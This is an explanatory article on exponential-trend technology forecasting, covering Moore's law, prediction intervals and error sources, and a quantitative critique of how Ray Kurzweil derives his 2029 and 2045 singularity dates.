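# Exponential-trend forecasts of technology and the uncertainty of their dates

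## What does an exponential forecast predict, and how can its date be wrong?

To make an exponential forecast, a forecaster assumes that a quantity that has been multiplying at a steady pace will continue to do so, then calculates how large it will be in a future year or when it will reach a given size. Engineers have forecast the capacity of computer chips this way since the 1960s. Other writers have used the same method to predict the dates of much larger events, especially the arrival of machines more intelligent than people.

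Specialists call the method trend extrapolation. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), it assumes that the future is a logical extension of the past. This can work well, but if the forces behind a trend change, the old data become a poor guide. A forecaster therefore needs to know why the trend rose as well as how fast.

### Moore's law and the logarithmic scale

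A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same proportion every year. That proportion is its growth rate, and the time it takes to double is its doubling time. Savings at 7 percent interest double about every ten years, whatever the balance. On an ordinary graph, exponential growth looks nearly flat for a long time and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the axis stand for equal multiplications (1, 2, 4, 8), the same growth is a straight line that can be extended with a ruler, and faster growth makes the line steeper. A quantity that starts at Q₀ and doubles every D years equals Q₀ × 2^(t/D) after t years, so its logarithm to base 2 rises by 1/D each year.

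The standard example comes from Gordon Moore, who in 1965 headed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) looked for the number of components per circuit that made each component cheapest. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package, but it also lowers the share of circuits that work, so the cost per component is lowest at some intermediate number. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" but saw no reason why it should not stay nearly constant for at least ten years, and so forecast 65,000 components per circuit in 1975. He based this forecast on a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

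Annual doubling had continued for ten years when Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, asked whether it could go on. The number of components on a chip had grown by a factor of about 65,000 since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in packing components together. A new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, wasted so little space that he thought cleverness could add only one more factor of four. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade, which would still put several million components on a chip within ten years.

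Ethan Mollick (2006) reports that charge-coupled memories failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, and that growth slowed almost at once instead of around 1980. He points out that Moore had the new growth rate right but the level wrong. Such an error can be large, because a quantity that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years, while one that doubles every two years grows less than 6-fold.

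A third version of the law, in which chip performance doubles every eighteen months, circulates widely in the press. Communications of the ACM's *Don’t Feel Bad If You Can’t Predict the Future*, a column on the record of forecasters, even credits it to the 1965 article, where the doubling is annual. Mollick concludes that "Moore's law" is really a series of different laws, each replacing the last as the industry changed, and that chip makers helped it along by setting their production goals to match. Both points weaken it as evidence that a line drawn in advance will hold. Still, the long-run pace is striking. Live Science's *Science history* mentions a chip of 2024 with 4 trillion transistors, and from 65,000 in 1975 that makes about 26 doublings in 49 years, or one every 1.9 years. (A record-setting chip is not the cheapest-per-component circuit that Moore began with, so the match is looser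 than it looks.)

### From a curve to a year

To get a year out of such a line, the forecaster picks something to measure, fits a curve to its past values and extends the curve. The forecaster also has to choose a threshold, the level at which the event in question is supposed to happen. The forecast is the year in which the curve crosses the threshold. For exponential growth the wait is

D × log₂(threshold ÷ present level),

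which is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to come.

Suppose an event needs a thousand times as much computing power per dollar as people can buy today. That is about ten doublings, since ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. If the doubling time is two years, the event comes in 20 years. If the doubling time is really a year and a half, it comes in 15 years, and if it is three years, in 30. The first three rows below use the three versions of Moore's law.

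| Doubling time | Growth per year | Gain after ten years | Wait for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (Moore, 1965) | 100% | about 1,000-fold | 10 years |
| 1.5 years (popular version) | 59% | about 100-fold | 15 years |
| 2 years (Moore, 1975) | 41% | about 32-fold | 20 years |
| 3 years | 26% | about 10-fold | 30 years |

Moore's prediction of 65,000 components by 1975 was a state forecast, meaning that he fixed the year and predicted the level. In a date forecast, the forecaster fixes the level or event and predicts the year. Both can be read from the same trend line, starting from either the year or the level, but people judge them quite differently. In the 1960s, researchers at MIT predicted that computer utilities, forerunners of today's cloud services, would be common by the 1980s. They were right about the technology, but according to Communications of the ACM, their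 date was off by 30 years.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives older examples of both kinds. A state forecast from 1977 was that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, which a reader can check with the right statistics. A date forecast from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would come into use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can score it, even though it gives a range, because the forecasters did not say how accurate a weather forecast must be to count as reliable.

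### Four sources of error

Even a forecaster with the right curve will miss by something, because progress is lumpy. A factory opens late, or a good idea turns up early. One simple way to write this down is the model that Hyndsight's *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post on the statistician Rob Hyndman's blog, uses as its example:

y(t) = y(t−1) + c + e(t).

If y is the logarithm of a technology's performance, then c is its average growth per year and e(t) is a new random shock each year. Performance therefore grows exponentially, with noise. Because the shocks accumulate, the spread of possible outcomes widens the further ahead one looks.

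The forecaster does not know c either and has to estimate it from past data, sometimes from very little. This creates parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers in a curve when the kind of curve is taken as known. As the table above shows, a forecaster who cannot tell whether the doubling time is a year and a half or three years cannot tell whether the forecast date is 15 or 30 years away.

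Curve uncertainty is more fundamental, because the growth may not be exponential at all. Many technologies follow an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling. Early on, it is very hard to tell from an exponential. Growth may also be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Moore faced a mild case of curve uncertainty in 1975, when the straight line he had drawn ten years earlier was about to bend. He could predict the bend because he knew which of the factors behind the growth was nearly used up, information that his five data points from 1965 did not contain.

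A forecast's date also depends on the threshold the trend must reach, which may itself be uncertain. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, where participants disagreed about the raw computing power of the human brain. A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of it. Most expected hardware to match it in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, and a ten-billionfold increase takes about 33. With a two-year doubling time, the same trend therefore reaches the brain's power in 2012 or in 2058. Better data on computers would not narrow that gap, because the disagreement is about the brain. It was also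 unclear whether matching the brain's power was the right threshold, since Vinge expected the software to be so tricky that thinking machines would need hardware well beyond the brain's.

Hyndsight also lists four sources of uncertainty, and the two lists are nearly the same. Hyndman splits curve uncertainty into whether the analyst chose the right model for the past and whether the process behind the data will continue. He doesn't list the threshold, and doesn't need to, because he deals with state forecasts, and only a date forecast requires someone to decide what level the event needs.

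### What a prediction interval means

Forecasters express such doubts in a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. If someone issues many 95 percent intervals and has judged the uncertainty correctly, about 95 percent of the outcomes will fall inside them. For exponential growth, it is natural to calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale and then convert its limits back. The converted interval has the same probability of containing the outcome (Chatfield, 1998, *Prediction Intervals*), but it becomes lopsided. For example, an interval that extends from half of 1,000 to double 1,000 runs from 500 to 2,000, so its upper limit is farther from 1,000 than its lower limit.

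In practice the intervals are too narrow. Analysts usually compute them with a formula that assumes the fitted model is true, so the intervals account for random variation but omit most other sources of uncertainty. Hyndsight reports a test on data not used to fit the models, in which 95 percent intervals from exponential smoothing, a common family of models unrelated to exponential growth, contained the outcome only 71 to 87 percent of the time.

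Chatfield recounts a worse case, in which ten economic models used data up to 1980 to forecast the price of oil in 1990. The forecasts were often far apart, and none of their ten intervals contained the actual price. An audit suggested that only about 20 percent of the total uncertainty was uncertainty about the future within the chosen model, which is normally the only part analysts count. Oil prices are not a technology trend, and the shocks of the 1970s made that decade hard to extrapolate from. But anyone who fits a single curve and reports how closely the points follow it can make the same mistake of counting only the uncertainty within the model.

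### Kurzweil, the singularity and dates without intervals

The best-known date forecasts of this kind come from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level artificial intelligence by 2029 and a "singularity" in 2045, and he repeated both dates in 2024. He derives them from exponential trends in computing and from his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, progress at an exponentially increasing rate.

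The word "singularity" has had several meanings. Stanislaw Ulam recalled that in the 1950s his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, spoke of ever faster technical progress that seemed to approach a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine smarter than any person designs a still smarter one, and so on. Vinge joined the two ideas, using "singularity" for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which our models of the future no longer apply. Kurzweil uses it for change so fast and deep that it breaks with all earlier human history, and he is more willing than Vinge to describe what comes afterward.

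These writers also differ in how they state their dates. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but one miss at odds slightly better than even is weak evidence about his judgment. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, but "surprised" could mean a one-in-five or a one-in-a-hundred chance of it falling outside those years. He gave calendar years because enthusiasts had been promising artificial intelligence within thirty years for thirty years.

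A bare year such as 2045 is harder to use. Someone planning a research program or a pension needs to know whether it means 2040 to 2050 or 2030 to 2100, because the sensible plan is different. If the event comes in 2052, one reader will call the forecast a near miss and another a failure, and Kurzweil's date alone gives no way to decide between them. Muehlhauser points out that a forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50 percent confidence, but poorly calibrated if they claimed 90. A forecast is also hard to score when the threshold for the event is unclear. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity was already under way, but in the same remarks he described one continuous curve without a decisive tipping point. Whether that puts the singularity inside Vinge's window depends on how one defines it.

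*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared nine attributes of past forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. But a ten-year horizon contains five doublings if each takes two years, and twenty if each takes six months. When doublings come faster, the same uncertainty about how many an event requires spans fewer years, but there may be many more doublings between now and any given year. This leaves open whether faster change should make us less sure of the dates, less sure of the state of the world at a given date, or both.

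## How does Kurzweil argue from growing order to dated predictions?

Kurzweil combines a theory of why change speeds up, which covers everything from the first cells to the World Wide Web, with a forecast of how much computing a thousand dollars will buy. His dates come from the forecast, which he makes much as Moore did, by fitting a curve to past machines and extending it. The theory contains no calendar dates, but he needs it to argue that the curve will continue after any particular technology reaches its limits.

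### Order, chaos and the time between events

Kurzweil set out the theory in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as the "Law of Time and Chaos". Under this law, the intervals between salient events lengthen as a process grows more chaotic and shorten as it grows more orderly. Kurzweil calls an event salient if it changes the nature of the process or significantly affects its future. The first half of the law, the "law of increasing chaos", covers the universe as a whole, in which the basic forces and particles appeared within a fraction of a second and later milestones took billions of years. The second half, the law of accelerating returns, covers evolution, where milestones come faster and faster. A review in The New York Review of Books pointed out that Kurzweil invented both the general law and the law of accelerating returns.

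In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil defines order as information that fits a purpose. For living things the purpose is survival, and for a stock-picking program it is making money. A string of alternating zeros and ones looks orderly but carries almost no information, because anyone can predict the rest of it. A recording of radiation from space does carry information, but doubling the file's length adds data but not order. A new theory that unites several older ones may be simpler than they were and still have more order.

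Kurzweil argues that the second law of thermodynamics doesn't prevent order from growing, because the law rules out a decrease in disorder only in a closed system, and evolution is not one. Evolution draws new options from surrounding disorder, such as mutations and changing markets, and keeps the few that work. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), a discussion printed in Partisan Review, he adds that this supply of disorder will last for at least another century or two. This is a fair answer to the objection from the second law, but it establishes only that order can grow, not that it grows exponentially.

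The exponential claim seems hard to check directly because order in this sense has no unit. There is no way to measure, for example, whether the eye fits its purpose twice as well as the fin. Edward Rothstein, a critic who took part in the same symposium, found the idea extremely suggestive because it makes the speed of change independent of any particular material or invention, but he added the condition "if indeed this is something that can be formalized". Kurzweil later wrote equations, but their variables are computing power, knowledge of how to build computers, and money, rather than order.

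### Two feedback loops and a relay of technologies

Kurzweil's essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) gives the fullest form of the argument for exponential growth, which rests on two feedback loops. In the first, each stage of evolution supplies better methods for creating the next, which makes progress exponential. For example, engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now use existing computers to design new ones. In the second loop, people spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and the extra money speeds up progress further, so the growth rate itself grows.

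Kurzweil cites the durations of major steps as evidence that the whole process has accelerated. The first forms of life took billions of years, the body plans of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, while the World Wide Web spread in less than a decade. Critics dispute what such lists prove. Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its first year.

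That number is somewhat high. The calculation produces it if each decade is counted at the rate reached only at its end, which is twice the starting rate for the first decade, four times for the second, and so on. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years. Kurzweil also thinks the acceleration is speeding up, which would raise the total, but he doesn't say by how much.

No single technology can sustain growth like this. Kurzweil calls each method of solving a problem a paradigm, and he accepts that every paradigm follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. Growth continues because another paradigm takes over. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum, and by then transistors were already being sold in portable radios. He counts five paradigms in computing so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single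 transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

Kurzweil's dates depend on new computing paradigms replacing old ones. Moore's law alone would have supported extrapolation only until 2019, and all of his main milestones fall after that. He therefore has to assume that the sixth paradigm will arrive on time and improve at the right pace. His direct evidence is that computing has successfully changed paradigms four times.

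### The 49 machines

To measure the trend, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 famous calculators and computers from throughout the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, his points curved upward. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

This can be reconciled with Moore's doubling time, which lengthened from one year to two, because Moore counted components while Kurzweil measures speed per dollar. Kurzweil points out that smaller circuits also run faster, so twice as many transistors running at twice the speed give four times the computing power every two years, which is a doubling every year. He prefers speed per dollar because it also captures improvements in how engineers organize a computer. The measure allows comparisons with machines built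 before the transistor was invented, and without those machines there would be little sign of a bend.

### From knowledge to a double exponential

Kurzweil then offers a small mathematical model to explain the bend. V is computing power per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power:

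V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W.

A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so this gives a constant doubling time. It represents only the first feedback loop. For the second, he adds N, the amount people spend on computing, and lets knowledge grow in proportion to spending as well as power:

dW/dt = kN(t)W.

Dividing both sides by W shows what this does. The left side becomes the growth rate of knowledge, and the right side is kN(t). The growth rate is therefore proportional to spending. If spending stays level, growth is exponential. If spending grows exponentially, as N₀e^(rt), then so does the growth rate, and the solution is

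W(t) = W(0) × exp[(kN₀/r)(e^(rt) − 1)].

This is a double exponential, with an exponential inside the exponent, so Kurzweil's assumptions do lead where he says they do. The formula he prints in the 2001 essay, however, is a different one:

V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t).

Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so this simplifies to Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²). It grows faster than an exponential, but its growth rate rises by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. That rate doubles between year 10 and year 20 and then takes until year 40 to double again, whereas the growth rate of a double exponential doubles at regular intervals. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, solves the equation correctly. The error did not affect his dates, because he read them from a separate curve he had fitted to data on the machines.

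Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and calls this conservative because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) had already tried the bolder assumption that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, so that V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, this gives ordinary exponential growth. If computers add knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, V becomes −1/t, which reaches infinity at t = 0. Moravec thought the assumption too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, but several weaker versions also reached infinity. He also noted that part of such a curve could pass for an exponential.

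A later note by Moravec (2003), *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, shows how little it takes to move from one kind of growth to another:

| Rate of growth, dx/dt | Result |
|---|---|
| x | exponential |
| x(1 + log x) | double exponential |
| x(1 + (log x)²) | infinity at a finite date |
| x^1.1 | infinity at a finite date |

Kurzweil's 2005 appendix considers the same possibilities and settles on the double exponential. He argues that the value of a network with n users grows roughly as n log n, which leads to an equation like the second row. He also finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and he thinks the data fit a double exponential. These are reasonable reasons to prefer it, but they don't measure the strength of the feedback, and the second and third rows differ only in a squared logarithm.

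The choice also affects what "singularity" can mean. A double exponential is finite at every date and has no special point. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) explains that the metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is difficult to see, and not to a point of infinity. His curve alone therefore doesn't determine the date 2045, and he has to supply a threshold.

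### The fitted curve and its dates

The curve that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century machines gives the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in a given year:

10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

In 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, or one calculation every 28 hours. In 1950 it is close to zero, or about one calculation per second, and in 2000 it is 9.4, or 2.5 billion per second. The formula gives average doubling times of 2.8 years between 1910 and 1950, 2.0 years from 1950 to 1966, and 1.3 years in the 1990s, which agree well with those he reports.

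Kurzweil uses the computing power of the human brain as a threshold. He estimates it by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The total for ten billion people is 2 × 10^26 calculations per second.

The date follows from solving the formula for the year. The logarithm of 2 × 10^16 is 16.3, and adding 11 and dividing by 6 gives 4.55. A quantity that starts at 1 in 1900 and grows 3.4-fold per century reaches 4.55 after log 4.55 ÷ log 3.4 = 1.238 centuries, in late 2023. The same steps reproduce all four milestones in the essay.

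| Milestone | Needed per $1,000 (calculations per second) | Kurzweil's date | Date from the formula | Doubling time by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One brain for $1,000 | 2 × 10^16 | 2023 | 2023.8 | 11 months |
| One brain for one cent | 2 × 10^21 | 2037 | 2037.6 | 9 months |
| All human brains for $1,000 | 2 × 10^26 | 2049 | 2049.3 | 8 months |
| All human brains for one cent | 2 × 10^31 | 2059 | 2059.6 | 7 months |

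The arithmetic is sound, but the curve is odd. Kurzweil says his data from 2000 on assume a simpler kind of calculation, suited to imitating neurons, that is at least 100 times cheaper than the conventional kind. He estimates that this makes a difference of about six years. But his formula has no jump at 2000 and gives his dates without any adjustment, so it's unclear how it includes this difference.

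The curve also does not fit the model that is supposed to explain it. On the curve, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century, or about 1.2 percent a year. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to spending, so spending should also rise by 1.2 percent a year. But in his 2005 book, Kurzweil has annual spending on computation rising from $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030, which is nearly 10 percent a year. At that rate, the model would shorten the doubling time from 14 months in 2005 to about six weeks in 2030, whereas the fitted curve puts it at ten months. The model gives a reason why growth might speed up, but Kurzweil relies on the shape of the past data to determine how fast.

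### How he gets to 2029

Kurzweil accepts that a computer with the brain's raw computing power would not automatically think like a person, so his 2029 forecast has a hardware part and a software part.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil compares several estimates of the hardware power needed to match the brain. One starts from Moravec's analysis of the retina. Programs need about a billion instructions per second to match the image processing in a small patch of retinal neurons, and the brain is some 75,000 times heavier than that patch, which gives roughly 10^14 instructions per second. An estimate based on the auditory system also comes to 10^14, and one based on a simulation of part of the cerebellum comes to 10^15. Kurzweil adopts 10^16 to be conservative. Simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10^19, but he thinks that is necessary only for copying a particular person's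 mind.

Kurzweil's chart shows $1,000 buying 10^16 calculations per second by 2025. He then argues that specialized chips could raise performance a thousandfold, saving about eight years, and that idle computers on the internet could add another factor of 100 or 1,000, so he brings the date forward to around 2020. The appendix to the same book gives 2023. The book therefore has three dates for one milestone, spread over five years, and he never presents them as a range.

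He expects the software to take about a decade longer, until the end of the 2020s. He relies on scientists reverse engineering the brain, citing as evidence that the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases both double about once a year. The research project AI Impacts examined this reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) and found that he never measures software progress in years or compares it with hardware progress. It is therefore unclear why the two should be ready at about the same time.

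Kurzweil's own estimate of software productivity makes the gap look wider. He says it doubles about every six years, which allows four doublings, or a 16-fold gain, between 2005 and 2029. His curve has hardware improving about 25-million-fold over the same period. The 2029 date may still prove right, since software could improve in ways that programmers' productivity does not capture. But it does not come from the curve the way the 2023 and 2049 dates do.

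### How he gets to 2045

Kurzweil dates the singularity with another calculation. He expects that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world will spend $1 trillion a year on computation. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new computers would provide 10^26 calculations per second, which equals his estimate for all living human brains combined.

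Kurzweil sets the date of the singularity at 2045 because he expects computing by then to expand human intelligence profoundly, not just match it. He predicts that by the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, and that the computers people buy in a single year will provide 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times the power of all human brains in 2005.

AI Impacts questions why the multiple should be a billion. That makes some sense as an upper limit, since something disruptive would surely have happened by then, but it's hard to see why doubling the world's total intelligence every year wouldn't be enough. The calculation also compares one year's production of computers with all human brains. AI Impacts considers this mismatch minor because computers last only a few years, so yearly production and the total stock of computers would be similar in size.

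The figures are also inconsistent with the rest of the book. According to the appendix, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second around 2049, not in the mid-2040s. The fitted curve gives only 2.4 × 10^24 for 2045, which would make that year's computers about 24 million times as powerful as all human brains instead of a billion times. Going from 10^17 in 2032 to 10^26 in 2045 would take 30 doublings in 13 years, or one every five months, but doublings on the curve are eight to ten months apart. Kurzweil also gives a higher figure for the early 2030s, 10^20, which includes specialized chips and borrowed computing power. Growth from that figure would match the curve's pace.

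None of these discrepancies moves the date by more than several years. But they suggest that 2045 is a round date chosen from a period when his numbers become enormous, and that another author could have picked 2035 or 2050 from the same curve.

### Large errors, small delays

At the symposium in 2000, Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil answered that this would hardly matter. In *Information Technology Symposium*, he says that being wrong by a factor of a thousand would mean a delay of nine years, a factor of a million 17 years, and a factor of a billion 26 years. The 2005 book gives shorter delays of about eight, 15 and 21 years.

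The reasoning is correct but incomplete. A factor of a thousand is only about ten doublings, and because Kurzweil's doubling times keep getting shorter, each further factor of a thousand takes less time than the last. The fitted curve gives delays of 9, 16 and 24 years from the 2023 date, close to what he told Rothstein. Vinge's workshop participants disagreed about the brain by a factor of ten million, which separated their dates by 46 years at a steady two-year doubling time. On Kurzweil's curve, the same disagreement would separate the dates by less than half as many years.

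But Kurzweil calculates all of these delays as if the curve is right and only the threshold is wrong. He gives no similar figures for an error in the growth rate or in how quickly that rate rises, and those errors affect the predicted dates differently.

Kurzweil dates the hardware milestone to "around 2023", but his own estimates imply a wide range. They put the brain's capacity between 10^14 and 10^19 calculations per second, levels that the fitted curve reaches in 2016 and 2031. Uncertainty about the brain alone therefore gives a 15-year range. He does give ranges for some quantities, such as 10^26 to 10^29 calculations per second for the computers produced each year in the early 2030s, but he attaches no probability to them, so they aren't prediction intervals.

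He is just as definite about shorter forecasts. Kurzweil (2006) gives the cost of a given amount of computing in 2010, and of reading a unit of DNA in 2012, as examples of what he could forecast if asked: "I can give you a figure and it is likely to be correct." In the 2005 book he defends this confidence by comparing technology to a gas. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas very accurately even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule, and he thinks unpredictable projects similarly add up to a predictable trend. The comparison works best if the projects succeed or fail independently. But chip makers share a small number of methods and, as Mollick found, set their goals by the same forecast. If a shared method stalls, it stalls for all of them, so the errors do not average out.

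### What the 2024 book keeps and changes

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps both dates and writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". He defines the 2029 milestone as a computer passing a demanding version of the Turing test, meaning that judges who exchange text messages with it and with people cannot tell which is which. He notes that forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their predictions from the 2040s or 2050s to dates as early as 2026, so that 2029 now looked late.

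In the introduction, Kurzweil gives a simpler version of the law of accelerating returns, in which information technology gets exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. This is the first feedback loop. This version of the law doesn't require a measure of order or an account of chaos, and it is much easier to test.

The trend has also changed. Kurzweil now describes the price-performance of computing since 1939 as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means a roughly constant rate of exponential growth. He reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, with a doubling time of about 16 months. His figures since 1959 give a doubling time of about 19 months, so growth has still accelerated somewhat. But the 2001 curve predicted doubling times of 14 months in 2005 and 11 months by 2023.

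Kurzweil also changed the threshold. In 2005 he defined the singularity as the year in which new computers would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence. In 2024 he defined it as the expansion of human minds "many millions-fold" by connecting them to computers. He still dates it to 2045, although the curve is now straighter and the multiple smaller. The smaller multiple might make up for the slower growth, but the two multiples measure different quantities, and the introduction contains no new calculation that links them to the year.

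## Should uncertainty grow as change speeds up?

Writers who agree that change is accelerating disagree about whether forecasts can still give reliable dates. Some think fast growth makes dates more reliable, because a mistake about how much an event requires then shifts its date by less. Others think forecasts should become vaguer, because each year brings more developments that nobody predicted. Each side is right about some kinds of error. They are also often discussing different forecasts, since the date of an event can become easier to predict while the state of the world in a given year becomes harder to predict.

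The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) describes this as a conflict between schools of thought about the singularity. In its strong form, the "Accelerating Change" school, which he associates with Kurzweil, holds that technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict "with fair precision" when it will cross a threshold. The "Event Horizon" school, which he associates with Vinge, holds that nobody can predict anything after minds smarter than ours arrive, just as nobody can predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing as well as it does. Yudkowsky concludes that extending today's Moore's law past that point, say to 2099, contradicts the Event Horizon view. But a forecaster could still date the arrival of such minds without knowing what they will do. The objection therefore does not apply to Kurzweil's forecast for 2029, but his hardware dates of 2049 and 2059 fall well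 after he expects human-level AI.

In *Die Nähe des Unbekannten* ("The Nearness of the Unknown"), the philosopher Hermann Lübbe argues that uncertainty grows as change speeds up, and his argument does not depend on superhuman minds. In a fast-moving society, he says, the unknown future moves closer to the present, and the period over which people can count on stable conditions shrinks. A textile manufacturer who bought machines around 1850 could run them for about thirty years, until they wore out. By 1880 machines were improving so fast that competition forced him to replace them after about fifteen years, even though they still worked, so he could plan only about half as far ahead.

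### How each kind of error moves a date

Suppose a technology is L doublings away from the threshold and grows at g doublings per year. The wait is

T = L/g.

If the forecaster misjudges the distance by ΔL doublings, the date moves by ΔL/g years, so the faster the growth, the smaller the shift. If growth is slower than expected by Δg, the wait increases from T = L/g to L/(g − Δg), a delay of about T × Δg/g when the error is small. If the forecaster overestimates growth by 10 percent, the date slips by roughly 10 percent of the wait, whether the technology improves quickly or slowly.

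For a state forecast, an error in years is instead converted into an error in the level. A forecaster who is off by d years near date t is off by g(t) × d doublings in the level, where g(t) is the growth rate at t in doublings per year. The same error in years therefore produces a larger error in the level when growth is faster.

To see the difference, take two technologies that should both reach their thresholds in 20 years:

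| | Doubles every two years | Doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the threshold | 10 doublings | 40 doublings |
| Delay if the threshold is eight times higher | 6 years | 1.5 years |
| Delay if growth is 10% slower | 2.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Level in year 20 if growth is 10% slower | 1/2 of the forecast | 1/16 of the forecast |

Faster growth also makes it easier to predict when a technology will reach a given threshold. The slow technology would need 80 years to make 40 doublings, and growth 10 percent below expectations would delay it by nearly nine years. Faster growth gives no such advantage when the predicted date is a given number of years away.

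This comparison assumes that forecasters make the same percentage error about fast and slow growth. There is some evidence that they might. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, split the error of a state forecast into a mistake about the growth rate, which builds up every year, and the random shocks that accumulate after the forecast. If the yearly shocks have standard deviation K and the forecaster has estimated growth from m years of data, the average squared error on a logarithmic scale after τ years is roughly

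K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from the shocks and the τ²/m term from error in the estimated growth rate. The two are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back, and the second is larger beyond that. Dividing the typical forecast error by the growth rate converts it to years, so if shocks were the same size everywhere, dates would be much more precise for fast-improving technologies. But across 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that shocks rise almost in proportion to the rate of improvement, which cancels most of this advantage.

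### Testing the rules on Kurzweil's curve

On the curve that Kurzweil fitted to a century of computers, a tenfold increase takes about 3.0 years around 2023 and 2.2 years around 2049. If the brain needs ten times as much computing as he estimated, his two dates slip by roughly those amounts. Smaller changes to the estimate barely move the dates. Between 2001 and 2005 he halved his estimate of the brain's capacity but kept the 2023 date, which is consistent with the formula because halving the threshold moves the date only eleven months earlier.

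An error in the curve's acceleration is more serious. The formula contains the constants 6.00 and 20.40, and their ratio of 3.4 is the factor by which the growth rate rises in a century. Lowering 20.40 by 5 percent reduces the ratio to 3.23. Because the formula starts from a fixed level in 1900, the time from 1900 to any later level then becomes 4.4 percent longer. The level predicted for 2023 arrives 5.4 years later, and the level predicted for 2049 arrives 6.5 years later. In 2023, $1,000 would buy about 50 times less computing than Kurzweil predicted, and in 2049 about 560 times less.

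This test is a little unfair to Kurzweil because the lower constant also makes the curve about ten times too low in 2000, an error a forecaster could catch by checking real machines. Someone who corrected the level in 2000 and kept only the slower acceleration would find delays of 1.0 and 2.2 years. But Kurzweil's own data allow a tenfold disagreement, since from 2000 on he counts a type of calculation that he considers at least a hundred times cheaper.

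A simpler test is to suppose that progress after 2000 falls 10 percent short of the curve every year, measured on the logarithmic scale. At a constant growth rate, this would delay the dates by 2.6 and 5.5 years. The delays are somewhat shorter on his curve because growth speeds up over time, so computers close the gap sooner.

| Error | Delay to the 2023 date | Delay to the 2049 date |
|---|---|---|
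| The brain needs ten times as much computing | 2.9 years | 2.2 years |
| The constant 20.40 is 5% too high | 5.4 years | 6.5 years |
| The same, with the level in 2000 corrected | 1.0 year | 2.2 years |
| Growth after 2000 is 10% slower | 2.3 years | 4.0 years |

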